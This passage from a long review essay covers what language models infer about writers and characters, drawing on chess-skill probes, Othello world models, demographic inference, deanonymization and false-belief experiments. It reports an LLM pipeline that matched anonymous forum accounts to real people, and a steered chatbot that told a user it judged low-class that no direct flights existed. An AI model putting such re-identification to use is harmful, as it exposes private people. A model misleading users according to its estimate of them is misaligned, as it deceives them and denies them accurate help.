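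The other results are weaker evidence. Subtracting the vector made the model play much worse, and Karvonen checked that more than 98 per cent of its moves stayed legal, but many kinds of interference would make a network play badly. The gain in games from the normal starting position was small, and some of it may be due to selection, because he reports the best result from the settings he tried. He also points out that the average rating in the training games was 1690, above the model's own level. From a normal start, the model may already have been playing about as well as it could.

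The model infers a trait of the players and uses it to predict their moves, which is author inference as described earlier. This trait is more than the tone of the words, since the quality of a move depends on the position, but it is still a single scale from weak to strong. Two players rated 1500 may lose for different reasons, one by overlooking knights and the other by attacking too early, and these results don't show that the model represents either habit. The estimate also doesn't require a human player, since a random number generator chose the twenty moves in the scrambled games and the model continued as if a weak player had chosen them.

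### How much a probe score proves

A probe on an untrained network can identify the stronger players about 70 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The network has learned nothing about chess, but its random parameters mix up the input without erasing it, so the probe can still pick out clues, perhaps the choice of opening or how often the players capture. Karvonen found that these probes became more accurate in the deeper layers of the untrained networks, which he called peculiar and left unexplained. The evidence that training taught the model about skill is therefore the gap of about 20 points between probes on the trained and untrained networks.

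Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general correction. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. A probe's result is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Karvonen's skill probe on the 16-layer network covers 69 per cent of the distance from the untrained network's accuracy, a rough baseline, to 100 per cent. The highest achievable accuracy must be below 100 per cent, because strong players sometimes play badly, and measuring against that lower maximum would raise the figure. But a classifier trained directly on openings and captures might beat the untrained network, and using it as the baseline would then lower the figure.

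Garg applied the correction to a well-known dispute about Othello, the board game in which placing a disc flips any enemy discs trapped in a line. In 2022 Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of Othello moves and looked for the state of the board in its activations. Their nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, had an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent on an untrained network. Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty did much worse. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes succeed if the squares are labelled "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

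An Othello move list already shows who placed each disc. Garg found that a classifier that uses this information but ignores flips gets 80 per cent of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe got only 74 per cent, which is no evidence that the model tracks the board. The mine-and-theirs probe got 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Karvonen used the same mine-and-theirs labels for chess.

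A model can also score well on a board probe when its internal board is fragile. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared Othello models trained on artificial games with others trained on championship games. Both kinds scored similarly on standard tests, including a board probe. When the researchers forced detours in the games, the model trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites this work to warn that probes may wrongly suggest a world model is sound. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes the middle position that the original Othello model has an internal board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

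Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. They avoided the weaknesses of board-reading probes by aligning the features the models had learned instead. They concluded that the evidence for an internal board is stronger than the earlier experiments had shown.

These doubts weaken claims that rest on a probe alone. Karvonen's two main claims have further support, because changing the model's internal board changed which moves it made, and changing its skill estimate changed how well it played. But these results concern only the pieces and the rating, and a model could represent both exactly without representing any of the player's thoughts.

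### Predicting a player of a given strength

Maia, the system that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe, takes the player's rating as given. They trained nine neural networks to predict human moves, each on 12 million games by players within one band of 100 rating points. Each network was most accurate for players at or near its own level, where it predicted between about 51 and 53 per cent of moves. The chess engine Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 per cent. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish searched made it play worse, but at every depth they tried, it still predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves.

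Maia predicts each move directly from the position and the moves leading up to it. Chess programs usually also search by trying out moves and the replies to them. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a short search to Maia, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The added search came from AlphaZero, a program designed to win, and it favours moves that hold up under analysis. People also look ahead when they play, but a person rated 1100 considers a few moves, misses some replies and stops early. A search that reproduced those habits might improve the predictions, so the result does little to undermine the claim that the best way to predict people is to simulate their thinking. It does show that reasoning well about the position is a poor substitute for knowing how people play it. Maia may still do some planning, because a network can do some looking ahead in a single pass.

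Giving Maia each player's previous six moves improved its accuracy by about 3 points. The rating was already fixed to within a narrow band, so the gain probably came from something other than overall strength, such as a plan in progress. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind human moves, and reports a 25 per cent improvement with a method meant to capture more of that thinking. This is some evidence that it is worth modelling more about players than their rating.

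*Maia-2* (2024) describes a newer version, a single transformer for all ratings, trained on 169 million games. It takes the players' ratings as an input, so researchers can examine what changes inside the network when it predicts a weaker player. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. For each position, the board and the network stay the same and only the rating changes.

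The researchers trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the final activations into moves. For ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The share still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating setting.

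A beginner who loses a rook has often failed to notice that it was under attack. Maia-2 detects the attack about as well at a beginner's rating as at an expert's, but at the beginner's rating it still predicts the losing move. In these positions, it keeps information that the beginner probably lacks and changes how that information affects the predicted move. A step-by-step simulation of the beginner would leave that information out.

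The probe scores also need some caution, because Maia-2 receives the board as input and many of the concepts follow directly from where the pieces stand. The retrained layer is better evidence, since it could only reweight what was already in the activations. But all the concepts describe the current position. Jiao and colleagues didn't test plans several moves long, and their results don't rule out a separate representation of what the player has noticed.

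### How a model can beat the players it learned from

A model trained to predict weak players' moves plays weakly if it chooses moves with the probabilities it has learned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that such a model can play better than any of those players if it samples at a very low temperature. They trained 50-million-parameter transformers on Lichess games, with a different cap on the players' ratings for each model. At that temperature, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

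Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely options. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. When T is near zero, the model nearly always picks its most likely move.

An invented position has one best move and three tempting mistakes. Each of three players finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes their own favourite mistake.

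| | Best move | Mistake A | Mistake B | Mistake C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 40% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Carla | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model of all three, T = 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model of all three, T = 1/2 | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Model of all three, T near 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every player is more likely to make their most common mistake than to find the best move. But the mistakes differ between players while the best move is the same for all of them, so the best move has the highest pooled probability. Sampling at a low temperature then works like a majority vote. Sampling at T = 1 has no such benefit. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a model that reproduces the pooled probabilities exactly can't do better on average than the best expert, because its result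 is the average of theirs.

The vote fails when most players make the same mistake, which may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player doesn't differ from a 2000 player in this way. In positions common enough to compare, mostly openings and endgames, the moves in the 1500 data were less varied.

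In the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Avoiding a few blunders can decide a game. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats denoising as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources, alongside skill selection and skill generalization. The paper studies all three using simulated experts who each have their own area of knowledge.

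The player rated 1500 who appears at low temperature needn't resemble anyone in the training data. The model can produce that player from the pooled probabilities, without a separate copy of Anna, Ben or Carla. Inferring the author would reduce the benefit of low temperature. If the earlier moves showed that Anna was playing, an ideal predictor would give her favourite mistake, A, a probability of 60 per cent, and sampling at a low temperature would choose it every time.

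## What models infer about an unnamed writer of ordinary prose

Unlike Lichess games, which list their players' ratings, most prose comes with no record of who wrote it. To test what a language model can infer about a writer, researchers need text whose author's age, home or name they can establish independently. Several groups have found or built such collections, and models infer a good deal about the writers from the text. The argument about writers' minds also depends on how much knowing about the writer lowers the model's loss, which is separate from how much the model can infer and is sometimes very small.

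### Traits inferred on request

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, sex, income and location. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most accurate, with 85.5 per cent of its first guesses correct. Accuracy also rose with size within a model family, from 51 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 to 66 per cent for the largest. Models could use slight clues, as when a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn" and GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers use a manoeuvre of that name. After a commercial tool removed place names, ages, dates and organizations from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 per cent of the time, down from 86 per cent.

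The researchers didn't ask the Reddit users about themselves, but read their profiles and recorded the traits they could work out, using web searches for the hardest cases. They assigned 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels (eight traits for each of 520 people) and tested the models on the 1,066 they were at least "quite certain" of. The 85.5 per cent therefore measures agreement with human readers on the quarter of cases where a human reader could tell, and isn't the accuracy to expect for a random trait of a random commenter.

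*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post, used the writers' own answers instead. It gave GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, about 300 words from the 2012 dating profile of each of several hundred people. The baseline predictor uses only how common each answer is.

| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Education (college or not) | 56% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
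| Age (over 30 or not) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

On sexuality, GPT-3.5 did much worse than the baseline, which scores well because nearly everyone in the sample gave the same answer. On age, it was more accurate than the baseline, but its probabilities did slightly worse on the Brier score, which penalizes misplaced confidence. Rescaling the probabilities fixed both shortfalls, so the model had picked up some information about these traits from the essays but was overconfident in its guesses. This matters for prediction because the training loss also penalizes misplaced confidence.

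People describe themselves in dating profiles, which makes it easier to infer things about them. Excluding profiles with words such as those naming the writer's gender lowered accuracy in inferring gender only from 90 to 88 per cent (the figures vary a little between runs). Accuracy was 80 per cent on essays that students wrote on set topics.

### Linking accounts to people

Recent work has moved from inferring writers' traits to identifying the writers themselves. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts and had a system built from several language models look for each person among about 89,000 accounts. The system could decline to answer, and with the threshold set so that 99 per cent of its proposed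 matches were correct, it found 45.1 per cent of the people. An older statistical method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities and employers, found 0.1 per cent.

A harder test used only opinions about films. The researchers split each Reddit user's film reviews into two profiles, according to where the user had posted them, and tried to match the profiles among 9,781 users. At 90 per cent precision (nine in ten proposed matches correct), the system matched 8.5 per cent of the users. The rate rose with the number of films the two profiles shared, from 3.1 per cent for users with one film in common to 48.1 per cent for those with ten or more.

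Lermen and colleagues point out that their figures probably overstate how many people such a system would find in practice. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. In these tests, the pool of candidates always included the person the system was looking for. The models may have seen some of the forum posts in training, although memory alone wouldn't explain why the results improved when the models had more time to reason.

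This is strong evidence that ordinary text contains enough information to identify many of its writers. It is much weaker evidence about what happens during next-token prediction, because the system summarized, searched and compared profiles in separate stages. *Language Models Model Us* recounts a more relevant demonstration, in which the writer janus showed that a base version of GPT-4 could name a well-known pseudonymous essayist, with 92 per cent confidence, from a 300-word comment. But that essayist has published a huge amount online, and an error rate can't be estimated from one case.

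### Inference that nobody asked for

A model that answers a question about a writer's age may have inferred the age only when it reached the question. If so, the inference would not have helped it predict the earlier text. Researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it infers traits unprompted.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, level of education or social class from the activations of a chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They used 13,900 conversations, written by language models, in which an imaginary user had one of these traits specified. One set of probes read the activations after an added sentence that began "I think the age of this user is", or the same for another trait, which comes close to asking the model for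 the answer. These probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate on held-out conversations. A second set read the activations at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added, and was 91 to 96 per cent accurate.

So the model has the information before anyone asks for it, at least for imaginary users. A language model told to write as a teenager may produce a caricature, which would be easier for a probe to recognize than a real teenager's writing. Chen and colleagues also had 19 people talk to the chatbot. According to *Language Models Model Us*, the probes' average accuracy rose from about 55 to 80 per cent as these conversations went on. The participants could see the probes' estimates while they typed, which may have changed what they wrote.

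The researchers then shifted the chatbot's activations along a probe's direction, for example towards an older adult in one run and an adolescent in another, and had it answer the same question both times. GPT-4 had to match each answer to its user, so guessing would succeed half the time. Over 30 questions per trait, it was right on 93 to 100 per cent with the second set of probes and 80 to 93 per cent with the first. The second set was slightly worse at reading a trait but better at changing the output, another case where how easily information can be decoded doesn't match how much the model uses it.

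Some of the effects were unpleasant. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights. When Chen and colleagues set the user's social class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

This shows that the chatbot keeps an estimate of the user and that the estimate affects its answers. But the answers are the chatbot's own words, not predictions of what the user will write, and the chatbot may have learned to track the user in post-training, for example because people rated answers pitched at their level higher.

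### What knowing the writer is worth

The value of a fact about the writer can be stated exactly. Let X be the next token, C the text so far and W the fact, such as the writer's age or name. For a predictor that already uses C as well as possible, learning W lowers the expected loss by the mutual information

I(W; X | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | C, W)

Suppose half of all diarists are grumblers and half are enthusiasts. When they give a verdict on a meal, grumblers complain four times in five and enthusiasts one time in five. Each verdict is a single word and depends only on the diarist's type.

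A predictor given the diarist's type has an average loss of 0.722 bits per verdict. A predictor without it must give complaint and praise equal probability at the start of the diary, for a loss of 1 bit, so knowing the type reduces the loss by 0.278 bits. After one complaint, the diarist is a grumbler with probability 4/5, and the probability of another complaint is 4/5 × 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.68. The expected loss on the next verdict without the type is then 0.904 bits, and knowing the type reduces it by only 0.182 bits.

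| Verdicts read so far | Value of being told the type (bits) | Saving from having inferred it (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.278 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.181 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.223 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.264 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.277 |

Each figure is an average over the diaries that the two types would write, and covers only the next verdict. The last column compares the ideal reader with a predictor that ignores the earlier verdicts, and it grows exactly as fast as the middle column shrinks. By the twentieth verdict, a "grumbler" label is almost useless, because the writer's type is already clear from the diary.

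By the chain rule for mutual information, the label's savings over a whole diary can't add up to more than the initial uncertainty about the type, which is 1 bit. The first ten verdicts account for 0.93 bits. The same kind of limit applies to names. Picking one person out of 89,000 equally likely ones takes 16.4 bits, so a predictor that already knew how each of them writes would gain an average of at most 0.016 bits per token from being told the name of the writer of a 1,000-token text.

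The saving from inference has no such ceiling, since a predictor that never infers the type loses 0.278 bits on every verdict. A more precise version of the argument's second step (that lower loss rewards tracking the writer's mental states) is that training rewards author inference in proportion to the bits it saves, averaged over all the text. If a diary has one verdict per 1,000 tokens, a perfect estimate of the type lowers the average loss by less than 0.0003 bits per token.

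### Models that are given the source or the author

The oldest check of this picture against real text discussed here comes from *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012). Its model treats each author as a set of preferences among topics, and each topic as a set of word probabilities. To produce a word, it picks one of the paper's authors at random, then one of that author's topics, then a word from that topic. On scientific papers, including author information improved predictions when they were based on only a few words of the paper, which matches the calculation above.

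Later work measured the effect in larger models, though often in units that are hard to interpret. *Large Human Language Models* (2023) reports that Delasalles and colleagues gave a network a learned description of each author and lowered its perplexity by 10 points on newspaper and academic text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, so the size of a 10-point improvement depends on the starting perplexity. A fall from 110 to 100 reduces the loss by 0.14 bits per token, while a fall from 30 to 20 reduces it by 0.58.

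*Human Language Modeling* (2022) proposes a second approach, which is to give the model the writer's earlier texts instead of a name or description. These texts can be worth far more than the 16.4 bits of a name, because they show how the person writes, which a real model doesn't already know for each person. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way and found that it did better on several tasks, but better task scores don't establish a lower loss. It is also unclear how personal the information has to be. *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) tested models given a group attribute, such as being over 45, against models given information about the individual. Neither kind was best overall across five tasks.

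Developers pretraining models at scale rarely know who wrote a document, but they usually know its web address. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

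The model learned faster as measured by the test questions, but its loss didn't improve. Its perplexity was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for a standard model trained on the same amount of text, which is about 0.01 bits per token worse.

The address affected the model's answers. The model got 60.9 per cent of commonsense questions right when they followed the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent when they followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The chess models' play also changed when Karvonen changed their estimate of the players' skill. But the addresses didn't have to be meaningful to speed up the model's learning. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was the same, so it was enough to mark which documents belonged together.

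Other studies disagree about which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but labels for quality, topic and format gave no clear benefit. Gao and colleagues had got nearly the same gain from short topic descriptions as from addresses. They also found the site name about as good as the full address, whereas in *Beyond URLs* (2025) the site name helped less than the full address. Gao's topic descriptions were written separately for each document, so they may have carried more detail than Fan's categories, but these results don't show whether that explains the difference.

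An experiment with artificial text explains some of this. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 related grammars, each made by choosing one of two sets of rules at each of five levels. For some networks, half the training strings began with labels showing which rules had been chosen at some or all levels. Those networks had a much lower loss when the test strings also had labels. Without labels, their loss was about the same as that of networks trained without them.

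But the networks trained with labels had become worse at inferring the grammar from the text. After five symbols, probes on the networks trained with three or five labels did no better than chance. The table shows the share of continuations that were grammatical when the networks were given no labels.

| Labels given in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
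| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A likely reason is that a label supplies its information at the start of a string, where inferring the grammar would otherwise have improved predictions the most. Inference was still useful for the half of the strings that came without labels, but the networks lost most of their ability to recognize a grammar early. Their average loss hardly changed, because the strings were between 32 and 243 symbols long and a few bad predictions near the beginning had little effect on the average. This fits the calculation for the diaries well. It also means that a model's average loss may be almost no guide to whether it can identify a writer from an opening sentence.

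### Style and topic without a mind

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it involves a model of a mind. People of different ages and professions use different words and write about different things, and a network that learns these patterns will predict their writing better.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, show that such patterns can be enough to tell novelists apart. They trained a separate small network from scratch on each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Herman Melville, then measured each network's loss on a book by each novelist that had been left out of training. In all ten runs, each book's loss was lowest on the network trained on its author's other work. None of these networks has a variable for the writer, because each was trained on only one, so they count as word statistics by the grades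 set out at the start.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with parts of the text blanked out. When they kept only the content words, such as nouns and verbs, the networks still reliably identified six of the eight novelists. With only function words, such as "the" and "of", the networks reliably identified five, even though these words reveal very little about what a novelist thought. With only the sequence of parts of speech, they reliably identified three, and the average effect across all eight was no longer reliable.

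(The gap in loss between the right and wrong network isn't the value of knowing the author, incidentally. A network that has read only Melville is worse at predicting Austen than one that has read both, and the second network could recognize Austen within a page.)

Topic also accounts for much of what models infer. Lermen and colleagues say that their system relies more on what people write about than on how they write it, and the author-topic model gets its gains from representing each author only as a list of interests. Topic can't explain everything, because GPT-3.5 identified the writer's gender 80 per cent of the time from the students' set essays, whose subjects the students hadn't chosen. Style could explain that result, and perhaps differences in opinion could too.

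The sceptic is right that these experiments don't show that a model represents the writer's mental states. Age and education are facts about a person, and a model can use them without representing anything the person believes or wants. *Language Models Model Us* says that it tested demographic traits because suitable data existed, and that beliefs and personality would matter more. It suggests measuring a model's understanding of someone by how well it predicts that person's words. But this is the model's loss on their writing, which could be low if the model captured the person's style very well but none of their opinions.

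The objection doesn't work against author inference. A network trained on one novelist can store her habits in its parameters, but one trained on millions of people has to infer from each text whose habits apply. A style that persists through a document is a fact about the writer. Chen's probes and interventions suggest that at least one chatbot infers such facts without being asked and uses them.

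Traits such as the author's age, style and favourite subjects stay fixed while a person writes, but a belief can change from one sentence to the next, when the writer or a character learns something. Two people in the same scene can also hold opposite beliefs about it. A profile of the author's traits would therefore not help a model track who knows what.

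## Stories in which someone holds a false belief

David and Marta bring home wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to chill. David comes back, ready to serve it, and the story stops mid-sentence: "David thinks the wine is in the". The next word should be "garage", although the wine is in the fridge.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave language models this story and others like it. In a second version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the next word should be "fridge". The wine starts and ends in the same places in both versions, so a reader who tracks only the wine will give the same answer to both and get one of them wrong. Psychologists call this the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner used in 1983 to study young children.

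The task tests whether a model can track a character's beliefs, not the writer's. The writer of the story knew where the wine was. But what people write often depends on beliefs like David's. A novelist who has David leave the room will later have him look in the garage, a journalist reports what a witness thought, and a diarist writes that she had been sure the door was locked. Sometimes the writer is the one who is mistaken. If David texts a guest about where the wine is, he will write "garage", and a model predicting his messages would have to keep his belief separate from the facts. The experiments below don't test whether models use the same mechanisms for writers as for characters.

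### Early success and small alterations

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski tested several language models on variations of the classic false-belief tasks and concluded that they could do about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) changed small details in Kosinski's examples. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed the original task but didn't recognize that the person's belief was different in the altered one.

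For the version Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorized the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But a model could still have learned the usual plot, in which the label is wrong and the character is fooled.

Kosinski presented his results as a dilemma, which *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) restates. Either the tests are valid and language models have a theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and know), or the models lack one and psychologists must reconsider the tests. But a test can be valid for children and not for models, because a child who passes hasn't read thousands of similar stories and so has fewer shortcuts.

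Ullman's alterations may also test more than one ability. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model that lacks this common sense about containers might still handle beliefs correctly once told what the person knows. Even so, the failures count partly against a model's ability to reason about beliefs, since working out what people believe usually involves working out what they can see.

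### Comparisons with adults

Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a broad set of theory-of-mind tests in 2024. Trott and colleagues focused on the false-belief task and tested 41 open models on 192 versions of 12 stories. The models predicted the next word, as in pretraining, and the study compared the probabilities they gave to the object's old and new locations. In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities shifted reliably depending on whether the character had seen the object being moved. The best models favoured the correct location 74.5 per cent of the time, and the average was 56.4 per cent. Of the 613 people who each completed one story, 82.7 per cent were right.

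A predictor of human text has to match what people write, including their mistakes. If people were equally accurate on every version, a predictor that took account of who had seen what would have an average loss of 0.66 bits on the choice between the two places, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that gave both places equal probability. This reduction of about a third of a bit applies only to the words that depend on somebody being misinformed, which are a small part of most texts.

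Trott and colleagues left out the strongest commercial models, some of which do better than people on other tests. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act so that others come to hold certain beliefs, which is harder than completing a sentence. Its statistics for false-belief tasks imply that GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people, 48 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and zero for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

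Another experiment, in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o for a known human bias. People who know where an object really is tend to give too much weight to that place when they predict where a mistaken character will look. GPT-5 showed no such bias and gave a probability of about 100 per cent to the container that fitted the character's belief. GPT-4o gave that container 43 per cent without information about the object's real location and about 77 per cent with it, the opposite of the human pattern.

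Researchers also generate harder stories automatically, looking for ones that models get wrong. *OSCToM* (2026) does this for beliefs about other people's beliefs, and concludes from earlier studies that models still have difficulty tracking beliefs in adversarial or socially complex settings. High scores on simple stories therefore don't guarantee a general ability to track beliefs, and they also don't show how a model reaches its answer.

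### Reading and changing beliefs inside a model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs in the activations of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or misses it. After each story, the researchers added a statement, for example that the pitcher contains almond milk. They trained linear probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character believed it. Each probe read one attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to later ones.

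Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance, but a group of heads in the middle layers gave more than 80 per cent accuracy. (The "self" in the paper's title refers to the probes for truth, which is a generous description, since they track only what is true in the story.)

The researchers then shifted the activations of the most informative heads towards the combination "the character believes this, but it is false" and asked the model what the character believed. They did the same with a chat model from DeepSeek.

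| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, unaltered | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, shifted | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, unaltered | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, shifted | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. Mistral got both versions of a story right nearly twice as often after the shift, and giving the out-of-date answer more often could not by itself explain that improvement. It could explain DeepSeek's result, because DeepSeek improved on one version and got worse on the other, while the share with both right barely changed. The same shift also raised Mistral's accuracy from 30 to 40 per cent on a different question about what an uninformed character would do next. So Mistral seems to use some representation of the character's belief, but these experiments don't explain how it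 forms one.

### Looking up a belief, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process through three post-trained models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct. This story follows their template:

> Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee.

If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model reaches the answer "coffee" as follows.

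1. It labels the characters and objects by order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where it also stores a label marking coffee as the second drink.
3. When it processes the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token, where it will produce the answer.
4. Attention compares these labels with those stored at each drink. They match the ones at "coffee", so the model retrieves the label "second drink".
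5. The model uses that label to find the drink again, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. It works rather like looking up a book's shelf number in a library catalogue and then using the number to find the book.

They tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. Suppose a second story mentions Carla and the cup first and has her fill the cup with tea. The researchers copied the activations at the final token of that story into the model while it processed the original. When they copied them from a layer after the 56th, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the final token held the word itself. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer in either. The copied activations must have carried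 the label "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. That result would be hard to explain if the model were only associating Carla with coffee.

In these stories, characters don't know about each other's actions unless the text says so. Asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer becomes "coffee". The model gives the added sentence its own label and uses that label while processing the question, between layers 24 and 31. The model may be retrieving the order label of the person Bob observed, but stories with only two characters can't distinguish this from other possibilities.

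The experiments used 80 stories with questions the model had already answered correctly, and the prompts instructed it to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. In the story template, no drink changes after a character has seen it, so characters may be unaware of a drink but never hold a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, where characters do hold false beliefs.

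### Keeping a belief apart from the facts

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied stories where a character's belief conflicts with the facts, mostly in base models. In one story, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The base models needed a few worked examples before they did both reliably. The researchers worded these examples differently from the test stories so that the models could not copy a pattern.

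They found a small part of the activations that holds the colour. Replacing it with the same part from another story changed the answer to that story's colour. A part identified using questions about belief worked almost as well on questions about fact, so it doesn't determine whether a model reports the belief or the fact. Yet in one post-trained model, a linear probe classified colour words perfectly by whether they came from the belief or the fact. Here too, a probe detected information in a place that doesn't control the answer.

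The model selects between belief and fact at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took the activations that mark a question as being about belief from a story with a third colour, such as green. They inserted these into a question about the cup that would normally get the answer "red". The answer changed to "blue" every time, not "green", so the activations had switched the answer from fact to belief without carrying over the third colour. Removing the corresponding part from OLMo 2 7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

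In some stories, the model had to infer what a character believed. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. The interventions that worked on stated beliefs also largely worked on inferred ones, which suggests that the models store both in much the same way. However, all this evidence comes from short stories built on a few templates, and the models were never asked what Carol would do.

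### What base models do without further training

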